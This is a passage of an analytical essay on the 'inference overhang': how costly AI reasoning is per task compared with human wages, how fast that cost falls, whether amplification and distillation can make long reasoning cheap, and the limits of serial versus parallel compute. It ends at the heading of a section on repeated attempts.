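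An AI's work can be cheap even when most of its attempts fail. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write tasks for training other language models and counted the cost of rejected work. A single session lasted under 50 minutes, but most sessions produced nothing usable, so the agents needed 202 to 410 minutes of work for each usable task. Each usable task still cost $4.81 to $27.69. A person paid $120 an hour would have to write one in less than 14 minutes to match the most expensive agent.

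The most recent prices come from *AgentTime* (2026), which tested whether agents can control how long they work. With each model at its maximum reasoning effort, 666 runs cost about $3,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol ($4.50 each), $9,000 for Claude Fable 5.1 ($13.50 each) and $12,000 for GPT-6 Astra ($18 each). The whole experiment used about 1,700 hours of agent time, at no more than about $50 an hour. By Ord's measure, an agent that did two hours of human work per clock hour would therefore cost at most about $25, and one that did half an hour of human work would cost at most about $100.

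Another study from October, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), also counted the time users spend waiting for an agent. It valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, and found that the waiting could cost more than the model. When it does, running the model for an hour costs less than $33.54. But if the user sits and waits, the work costs more than the model's bill.

All these prices are what customers pay, which may differ from what the computing costs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argued in March that AI companies were keeping prices low to attract users and would raise them to show profits before selling shares to the public. If prices doubled, work that AI does for 5% of the human cost would rise to 10%, which is still far cheaper than a person, but work that already costs about as much as a person's would become about twice as expensive.

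None of these studies repeats Ord's calculation on 2026 models, so the trend in hourly cost remains unmeasured. The 2026 evidence favours Greenblatt on most work that models can already do, where the cost seems to be a modest fraction of a person's wage. Ord's concern still applies to the hardest work a new model can do, because that work lies near the end of the model's curve, where costs rise fastest.

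### Many workers or more compute for each

A low share of the human cost has two consequences for the overhang. Many workers can start on the first day, and each of them could use far more compute before a person became the cheaper choice. Let w be the human wage per hour, s the model's share of it, and B the value of everything the chips can produce in an hour at the model's list price. The number of worker-equivalents is

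B ÷ (s × w),

and the owner can multiply the compute per task by up to 1/s before the model costs as much as a person.

Suppose a company's chips supply $1.2 million worth of compute an hour, which is equal to the wages of 10,000 programmers at $120 an hour. If an AI that does one programmer's work costs 5% of the programmer's wage to run, the company can run 200,000 of them, or run 10,000 and give each 20 times the compute. If the AI costs 100% of the wage, the company can run 10,000 with no compute to spare.

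The number of workers could vary within one model. Running GPT-5, the same chips could supply about 92,000 worker-equivalents on 45-minute tasks at $13 an hour. On two-hour tasks, they could supply only 10,000 until the price fell, or 5,000 after allowing for failures.

The factor of 1/s is only a rough guide to the unused inference budget. The budget can be larger when no person can do the work, or when an answer today is worth far more than one next month, because the human wage is then too low a limit on spending. It can also be much smaller once the model's curve flattens. On GPT-5's curve, a 25-fold increase in spending increased task length less than threefold.

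## How quickly does a costly capability become cheap?

Ord's hourly costs and his 1% figure both describe a model near its release. If the cost of the same work then falls quickly, a company that starts with few AI workers will have many within a year or two. Long reasoning would then only delay the overhang.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, and that a company pays for those outputs on every use but can spread the cost of training over all its customers. It objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best when they came out, so his comparison could not show how cheaply later models do the same work. Epoch AI estimated that reaching a given level of capability gets very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Kidd and Wiblin had used the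 upper end of that range.

Epoch AI's main measured case uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, on a high reasoning setting, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled, and tracking that price alone would have suggested that the work was getting more expensive.

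### Where the savings come from

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the cost per token. Tokens get cheaper when a small model learns to match a larger one, for instance by imitating its reasoning, or when engineers use chips more efficiently. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026), from launch prices of $1 and $6 (The Decoder). OpenAI also said that a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped rewrite the code that runs its models, and that this reduced serving costs by 20%. That saving explains a factor of only 1.25 in a fivefold price cut, so the rest must have come from other savings or a smaller profit margin.

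Models can also learn to use fewer tokens. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned much more briefly than Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol used up to 54% fewer output tokens on coding tasks than models of similar performance. Better chips reduce the cost of every token. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023.

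Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They combined test results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of each model's test run, including all the tokens it used. They then dropped any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. Among the remaining models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a mock version of AIME.

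For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the cost fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both tests. Competition keeps sellers' profits on these models small, so prices should stay close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues divided this rate by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining fall of about threefold a year to algorithms, which here include better training data and more efficient model designs. They attributed the difference between open-weight and other models to competition.

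Only some causes of falling prices increase the number of AI workers a company can run. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms lets it run more workers on the chips it already has. Better chips add workers only after the company has bought them. When competition forces the company to accept a smaller profit, its customers pay less but its chips do no more work.

### The fall since 2023

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a fuller study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date since 2023, again counting the tokens it used. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to reach a certain score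 on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop.

The price of a new level of performance fell fastest just after a model first reached it. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports average falls of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the price about 75-fold, and the second less than 5-fold. Emberson and Roodman suggested, without testing it, that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is lost profit, and the company's own cost of running AI workers would fall more slowly than the market price. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also distinguishes between cost and price.

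Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests, which makes ability look cheaper than it is. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that some of the tests included random elements to prevent this, and that costs fell faster on the tests without them. This suggests that training for the test explains some of the measured fall. It probably doesn't explain most of it, since even the cost of solving the game puzzles, which fell most slowly, dropped at least sevenfold a year.

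In February, Epoch AI had raised two other doubts. Small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the savings on real work. Models below a certain size also probably cannot act as capable general agents, however they are trained, and costs may fall more slowly as models approach that size.

The evidence is weakest for work that resembles a job. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that costs fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but they had only 13 data points. The 90% confidence interval runs from costs rising by a factor of about 1.5 a year to costs falling by a factor of 32, so the result is compatible with no progress.

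### Why the best models still cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Each test had only five to seven record-holders, so this range is much less certain than their estimate of how fast cost falls at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, the best score available for a limited budget had levelled off. When they held the cost of a run constant, performance on that test improved about half as fast as it otherwise appeared to. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two tests.

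The cost of matching an old score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. *The Price of Progress* gives an example in which inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but a score one percentage point higher takes 100 times as much inference. The new record then costs 10 times as much as the old one did, while matching the old score costs a tenth as much as before.

Together, the two rates determine how much more the newest ability costs than last year's. Suppose last year's record cost $1 per question. If record costs tripled and the cost of a fixed score fell fivefold, this year's record costs $3 and last year's score costs 20 cents, a 15-fold difference. With the highest rates, 18-fold and tenfold, the difference is 180-fold. A company could therefore have a small supply of its most capable AI workers and a very large supply of workers as good as last year's best, both on the same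 chips. If the trends continue, the scarce workers will become plentiful, but by then the company will have more capable workers that are scarce.

### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a slower fall in price. It covers the whole market for text and code models rather than the cheapest way to reach each score. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability built from benchmark scores, then estimated how the price per token changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026.

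His main estimate is that the price of tokens of a given quality fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of about 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The posted prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. Almost all the decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they surpassed. Two months in 2025 accounted for half of the total change, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

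Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed capability level, which is closer to Epoch AI's method. That price fell 37% a year when the level was set at the median model of January 2025, and 57% a year when it was set at the top quarter. *The Price of Progress* reports a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. The rate for capabilities that are already common is therefore a poor guide to how fast a new one will become cheap.

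These token prices exclude savings from using fewer tokens, which accounted for the entire fall in the FrontierMath case. Zhu also estimated the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. His central estimates ranged from a large yearly rise to a large yearly fall, depending on the method, and every interval included zero. An August 2026 version of the paper reported a per-task result, which he withdrew in November.

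The reason is a lack of data on token use. Zhu had one count of the tokens each model used on a fixed set of tests, taken in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His per-task prices also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest for some score. He acknowledged that he could not test their 13-fold figure with this data. The main evidence for a fall of at least fivefold a year in the cost of whole tasks therefore still comes from benchmarks.

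### From a few workers to many

Suppose a new model needs so much reasoning that, on launch day, its owner can run only 1% as many worker-equivalents as a cheap model with the same ability would have provided. The shortage would last until falling costs and a growing fleet of chips together increased that number 100-fold.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and *Trends in AI* gives the same rate for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Some of this fleet growth comes from better chips, which also lower the cost per task, so the calculation must count them only once. Spending on the leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, which implies that performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.43, and Epoch AI's latest figure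 is 1.49, so 1.4 is a reasonable middle value.

Let F be the yearly fall in cost, H the part of that fall due to better chips and G the growth of the fleet. The number of workers then grows by a factor of G × F ÷ H each year, and the time needed to make up a shortfall of S times is

years = log S ÷ log(G × F ÷ H).

If costs fall fivefold a year, the workforce grows about 9-fold a year (2.5 × 5 ÷ 1.4) and takes 2.1 years to grow 100-fold. If costs fall tenfold a year, it grows about 18-fold a year and takes 1.6 years. The choice of H matters less than the other inputs, and any value from 1.3 to 1.5 changes these times by less than a month.

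| Assumption | Years to reach the cheap model's launch-day workforce |
|---|---|
| Costs fall 5 to 10 times a year | 2.1 to 1.6 |
| Costs fall 13 times a year, as in Epoch AI's September study | 1.5 |
| Only algorithms help, at 3 times a year | 2.3 |
| Costs fall 40% a year, Zhu's rate for tokens | 4.2 |
| The fleet grows but the compute per task does not fall | 5.0 |
| Costs fall 5 to 10 times a year but the fleet does not grow | 3.6 to 2.3 |
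| The model starts with 5% of the workers instead of 1% | 1.4 to 1.0 |

The row for algorithms may be the best guide to a company's own workforce, because it leaves out changes in profit margins. The last row uses 5%, which is Ord's figure corrected for the higher running cost of a larger model. Because the formula is logarithmic, errors in the starting shortfall have a limited effect. A 1,000-fold shortfall takes only 50% longer to close than a 100-fold one.

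The calculation also assumes that the owner gives the new model the same share of its fleet throughout. If the owner moves chips to a newer model after a year, the workforce grows more slowly.

At the main rates, the number of workers doubles every three to four months. Developers would have more time to respond than if all the workers arrived on the first day, but the growth is unlikely to be smooth. According to Tom's Hardware, costs on FrontierMath barely moved for a long time and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A new model that does the same work with a fifth of the compute gives its owner five times as many workers as soon as it is ready. Part of the postponed overhang could therefore arrive suddenly, with the release of a cheaper model that is no more capable than the last.

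### From three times a wage to parity

The second illustrative calculation concerns when an employer would choose an AI over a person. Suppose a model initially costs three times what a person would charge for a job, and its cost falls sevenfold a year. The model would match the person's price after log 3 ÷ log 7 = 0.56 years, or about seven months. This calculation needs no correction for hardware or profit margins, because an employer benefits from a lower price whatever the reason for it.

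If the price falls fivefold a year, parity takes about eight months, and if it falls tenfold, a little under six. It would take about three months if the price fell by 66% a quarter, the rate Emberson and Roodman found for new levels of performance, and more than two years if the price fell by only 40% a year.

The time to reach parity with human wages grows more slowly than the starting price. Work that first costs 10 times the wage reaches parity in 14 months at the sevenfold rate. Ord's system at $10,000 an hour, about 83 times a programmer's $120, would take about two years and three months if its price kept falling at that rate.

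## Can expensive reasoning be trained into a cheaper model?

Competition and better chips make a new ability cheaper after its release, but a company can achieve some of that reduction beforehand. It lets a model reason at great length, keeps the good results, and trains another model to produce them with much less reasoning. The company pays for the long reasoning once, and every copy then costs less to run. If this works well enough, the launch-day shortage behind Ord's 1% figure might never appear.

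Ord discusses this possibility in the second half of his Forethought essay, as inference scaling during training. The procedure has two steps. Amplification gives a model more compute for each task, which improves its answers. Distillation then trains a model to reproduce the better answers without the extra compute. The developer repeats both steps with the new model, which starts from a higher level.

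### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the AI company DeepMind started with a neural network that played at random and trained it in rounds of four steps.

1. The network looked at a position, gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win.
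2. A search program ran about 1,600 simulations of the moves and replies that might follow, consulting the network in each, and then chose a move. Its choices were usually much stronger than the network's own first suggestions.
3. The program played both sides of the game in this way until one side won.
4. Training adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates came closer to the actual result.

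The better network made the next search stronger. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and compared it with earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

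| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network evaluates the board once and plays the move it rates highest. Ord puts its play at roughly the level of a human professional. Training therefore turned a network that played randomly into one that plays this well with less than a thousandth of the compute per move that the version with search uses.

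Search was still necessary after this training, since it added 2,130 Elo points. With a 684-point advantage, AlphaGo Lee would beat the network alone in about 98% of games. According to Ord, progress stopped when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices. A company that achieved the same with a language model would have cheap copies far better than its old ones, and a limited supply of even better copies that use more inference compute.

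Go is an easy case because the rules determine the winner of every game automatically and without error. The program can also play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. Few jobs are like this. A company that wants to train a model to write good legal advice has no rule for scoring the advice, and may wait years to find out whether it was sound.

### The same cycle with language

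Ord's version for language models would start with a model such as GPT-4o and amplify it with long hidden reasoning, as OpenAI did in o1. The next model would learn to give o1's final answers without the hidden steps, and the cycle would repeat. Ord was unsure whether this would work, because the gains might level off quickly, each round might take too long or need a larger model, and the engineering could take years.

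Gwern was more confident in January 2025, arguing in a comment quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had built o1 largely to produce training data for its successor, o3, rather than to serve customers. Whenever o1 reaches a right answer, OpenAI can cut the dead ends out of the reasoning and train o3 on the clean version.

The chips needed to make such data would not be a serious obstacle. At 3.5 million tokens a second, the training fleet writes about 300 billion tokens a day. If each solved problem takes ten attempts of a million tokens, the fleet produces about 30,000 solutions a day. For comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger model to train two smaller ones by imitation. A leading company would want many more, but it could collect about a million in a month.

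It is harder to know which solutions are worth keeping. A reader who replied to Gwern asked where the feedback would come from outside programming, formal proofs and other work that a computer can check. Nobody has such a reliable test of whether a book summary is good. A model that thought for longer might therefore return something worse than its first guess, and training would then teach it the worse answer. Other readers suggested checking how well someone could reconstruct the book from the summary, or using a second model as the judge. The first reader doubted that training with a judge could take a model beyond what the judge knew. If people supply the questions and answers instead, progress depends on how hard a problem they can grade.

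Ord suggested generating many essays, editing them over several rounds and keeping those that score best for originality, insight and lack of detectable errors. This would raise quality as long as the judging is better than the writing, but errors the judge cannot detect would stay in the training data. Gwern also allowed that if this kind of training brings no gains in distant subjects, it might raise benchmark scores sharply once, after which progress would return to its normal pace.

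What the new model imitates matters as much as how the company selects the examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) distinguishes between training on a teacher's full reasoning and training on only its final answer. A small model that copies the full reasoning costs less per token but still writes many tokens. A model that learns only the answers can skip the reasoning, as Ord's cycle requires. A model trained on Gwern's edited transcripts falls in between, because it still reasons, but less wastefully.

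A company could also use long reasoning to write text for pre-training a larger model. Ord cites court documents in which Meta staff called LibGen, a library of pirated books, essential to matching the best models, although the web held about 30 times more unused text than such a model needed. He took this as a sign that good text was scarce. If reasoning models can supply good text, a company can go back to raising ability through pre-training. It could then run more copies of the model as workers on the first day of deployment than if it had raised ability through longer reasoning.

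### How much reasoning can reinforcement learning save?

More reinforcement learning also lowers the cost of reaching a given score, because the model needs fewer tokens. Ord used OpenAI's two o1 charts to estimate how much reinforcement learning it takes to replace extra inference. Each chart covers a factor of about 100 in compute. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Accuracy rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

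Ord checked this against OpenAI's later releases. A chart for o1 and o3 showed accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI gave o3 about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. On two other tests, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. That would be consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though Ord had no figure for GPT-5's training.

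By this rule, increasing reinforcement learning by some factor reduces the number of tokens needed by the square root of that factor. The table shows the results for two starting points, one where reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training and one where the two use the same amount.

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Reduction in tokens for the same score | Total training cost, starting from 1% | Total training cost, starting from equal |
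|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.1 times | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2 times | 50 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 100 times | 5,000 times |

A company that has spent 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training could cut its tokens tenfold by doubling its total training bill, but a hundredfold cut would multiply the bill by 100. Ord took a chart from xAI to suggest that Grok 4 had already reached equal spending on the two in July 2025, and he thought other companies were close. From that point, even a threefold cut is expensive because it takes ten times as much reinforcement learning. That pays for itself only if the company has so far spent less than about 8% as much on reinforcement learning as it expects to spend on running the model.

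Epoch AI replied in its February 2026 newsletter that Ord had estimated his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The complaint about missing numbers is only partly right, because Ord's November version includes a copy of the o1 charts that OpenAI had labelled with relative amounts of compute. Epoch AI also argued that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and that methods had probably improved a lot since then.

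Epoch AI, for example, cited a comparison in which a newer method, ScaleRL, gained more than twice as much from each multiple of compute as an older one, GRPO. If a twofold improvement applied to OpenAI's models, 100 times more reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference. Epoch AI warned that the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. It also noted that Ord's figures mostly leave out gains from attempting a problem several times, so the returns to inference may also be better than he estimated.

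Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed ScaleRL in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that scores followed an S-shaped curve,

gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ),

where C is the compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B the steepness. If B is 1, nine times M produces 90% of the possible gain and 99 times M produces 99%. No amount of compute raises the score above A.

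Most of the design choices tested changed how fast a model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. On a curve like this, the benefit of ten times more training depends on how close the model already is to its ceiling. Ord's figure of 10,000 may fairly describe the middle of OpenAI's curves in 2024 and 2025, but it is a poor basis for predicting the results of a different method or a model near its ceiling.

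Better data have been slow to appear. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still found few studies on the subject in October, and companies keep the training curves of their best models confidential.

Training a model to imitate good solutions may shorten its reasoning with less compute than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of tokens and learn only whether the result was right or wrong, whereas a model that imitates a good solution learns from every token. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as ordinary text prediction. Some model must still find the solutions, but others can then learn from them without repeating the search.

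### Shorter reasoning in practice

Several research groups have trained models to reason more briefly. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li and Duo, 2026) reports answers 20 to 40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy. A model trained only on mathematics also gave shorter answers in programming and general knowledge. An agent that fixes software used 67% fewer tokens when trained with the same method. The same chips could then complete about three times as many of these tasks, if the compute per token did not change.

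*CAC-CoT* (2025) reports accuracy similar to that of comparable models, with reasoning about a third as long. The largest reduction comes from *System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025), which moved the reasoning out of text and into the model's internal calculations, with shortcuts for the easy steps. This cut the number of tokens by 91% and made the model more than 20 times faster, with results comparable to those of ordinary training on written reasoning.

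Savings of 3 to 20 times would make up much of a hundredfold shortage, though these are laboratory methods and may save less on the best commercial models. Meta trained Muse Spark, a commercial model from 2026, with a related method that penalises long thinking. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer and then learned to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens. Meta calls this "thought compression". *Life After Llama*, a report on the release, lists the model's size and training methods among the details Meta did not disclose, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute the compression saves.

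More total training compute also seems to reduce the number of tokens a model needs. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the GPQA Diamond results of models whose training compute differed about tenfold. To score 70%, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and those with more needed 111,000. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure is a much larger saving than Ord's threefold one, although many of the training figures are estimates and the models also differed in other ways.

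### What the cheaper model loses

Training a model to reason briefly is not always easy. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models thought for too long about simple questions and still got too many of them wrong, and that existing methods for training them to reason efficiently had limits.

Imitation can also damage other abilities. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 40,000 solutions, Gemma got worse in every area they tested outside mathematics. Qwen got worse in many areas but improved in some, and on GPQA Diamond it beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the teacher, a larger Qwen model that had more in common with Qwen3-14B than with Gemma. A company that distils its own models has the same advantage, but it still has to check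 for losses in subjects the training data did not cover.

Reinforcement learning had a less obvious drawback. The trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions and found that Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. Training had made some successful approaches more common and others so rare that they might not appear even in a thousand attempts.

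Training did not always narrow the range of problems the model could solve. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. In the strategy comparison, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Where the range does narrow, the company gets cheaper ordinary work but gains less from making a thousand attempts at one problem. Distillation can then restore the number of AI workers the company can run while shrinking the unused inference budget.

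Some reasoning is also long because the task needs many steps. A proof may still be long after its dead ends are removed. Epoch AI observed that harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to fit more of them into a single pass through the model, the calculation that produces one token. Models are rapidly getting better at reasoning within a single pass, but Epoch AI thought this might depend partly on making them larger, which raises the cost of every token.

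### Progress behind closed doors

When a company sells long reasoning to customers, the public can see a new ability while it is still scarce and expensive. Ord concluded that inference during training would have nearly the opposite effect, because a company could take its best model through several rounds of amplification and distillation without telling anyone, and release only the last one. This process would cross the training compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but according to Ord the Act requires oversight only at deployment. Policymakers and the public would have no chance to try the intermediate models, so they would be less likely to regulate them and less prepared for a more abrupt release.

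Suppose a company's chips could run a million AI workers using an ordinary amount of compute each, but only 10,000 of a new model that reasons 100 times longer. If the company releases the new model immediately, customers start with 10,000 workers. Spending six months on distillation first would raise that to 100,000 if it cut the compute per worker tenfold, or to a million if it eliminated all the extra compute. Outsiders would see nothing during those six months. The company would also give up six months of sales, which is a reason to release early if a competitor is close behind.

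A company can also sell a model while using it to train the next one. If Gwern was right about o1, OpenAI did this, so outsiders saw at least that stage of its progress. Progress stays hidden only if a company trains on the output of its intermediate models and doesn't release them.

Public data cannot show how often companies run this cycle. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for it are in place, because inference is getting cheaper and companies increasingly train models smaller than the standard recipe recommends, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. Small models reduce the cost of both generating training data and serving customers, so the trend is weak evidence that any company is running the cycle. Ord recommended requiring companies to disclose what their current models can do and what greater capabilities they plan to build soon.

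## How much compute can one problem use, in sequence and in parallel?

Distillation does not remove the need for compute on the hardest tasks, so the size of a new overhang depends on how much compute an owner can usefully apply to one problem. The chips in the earlier derivation together generate 3.5 million tokens a second. A model generates the tokens in a chain of reasoning one at a time, so a single chain running at 100 tokens a second uses only 1/35,000 of that capacity. To use the rest, the owner has to run other chains in parallel, then choose between their results or combine them.

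### The speed of a single chain

At 100 tokens a second, a chain grows by about 8.6 million tokens a day. It would take 116 days to reach a billion tokens, which the whole fleet could write in under five minutes. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one recent model has already used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. The work was part of MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The run may have been far shorter than 116 days, since the model may have only read some of those tokens, not written them.

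A company can serve one chain faster, but each token then costs more. To write a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and it can extend many chains with each read. Faster responses require smaller batches of chains, which leave more of the chip's capacity idle, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) noted in *Large Language Monkeys*. Different hardware can also speed up a chain. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) cite the Cerebras CS-3, a processor made from a whole silicon wafer, with very fast on-chip memory. Even at ten times the speed, or about 1,000 tokens per second, a chain of a billion tokens would take almost 12 days.

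Liu and colleagues argue that for many important problems, parallel computation cannot make up for too few sequential steps. In their Sudoku example, many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra people don't help, even if the total amount of work is the same.

They formally define a problem as parallel if a circuit of practical size can solve it in a number of successive steps that grows much more slowly than the input's size (as a power of its logarithm). Any other problem is inherently serial. One of their examples of a serial problem is predicting the paths of many colliding particles, since each collision changes the next. Most theorists believe that inherently serial problems with practical solutions exist, but nobody has proved it.

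This matters for language models because each pass through a standard model has a fixed number of layers, and so performs a fixed number of successive steps. Writing out reasoning adds passes. In an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck that Liu and colleagues cite, longer chains of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, on average across four mathematics benchmarks. Majority voting is a weak way to use parallel compute, though, so a better parallel method might still match longer chains. The theory also describes the worst case. Many real instances of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

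The better method also depends on whether tokens or time is scarce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that serial reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, but parallel voting could reach it up to 1.6 times faster.

Each token also costs more as a chain fills the model's context, the text it can currently see. Brown and colleagues estimate the operations needed for each token as

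2 × (N + 2 × layers × width × context),

where N is the number of parameters, width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token, and context is the number of tokens so far. Llama-3-70B has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so the second term overtakes the first at about 53,000 tokens. If its context could hold a million tokens, writing the next one would take about 20 times as much computation as writing the first.

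Newer designs reduce this growth, but models still have a maximum context. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also lists difficulty in using very long contexts among the obstacles to serial reasoning. An agent on a billion-token task therefore has to work through many shorter contexts, carrying information between them in summaries and files. Each summary may leave out something that a later step needs.

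### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More steps can also make the answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions to produce this effect. In a typical question, they tell the model it has an apple and an orange, include up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or code, and ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. When the irrelevant text was mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time when told to reason at length.

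In a second experiment, the researchers let models determine the length of their own reasoning, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. This result is harder to interpret, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. R1's accuracy did not fall in the same way when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

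The effect depends on the task. The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, and OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the fruit questions when the researchers set its budget. The tests also used 2025 models. But an agent searching a large collection of documents will read a lot of irrelevant text, so the weakness could matter in practice.

Later evidence on agents is also mixed. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites a comparison in which higher reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. It also cites findings that one long chain eventually does worse than parallel sampling with the same budget. The second finding is compatible with Aggarwal and Welleck's result if long chains do better at first but level off sooner.

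Giving an agent more time may add little even when it can check its progress. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), using Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a machine learning task scored out of 100. Agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Running two agents that shared notes for six hours, which used the same total compute as one agent for twelve, raised the average by 5.4 points.

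### Many attempts at the same problem

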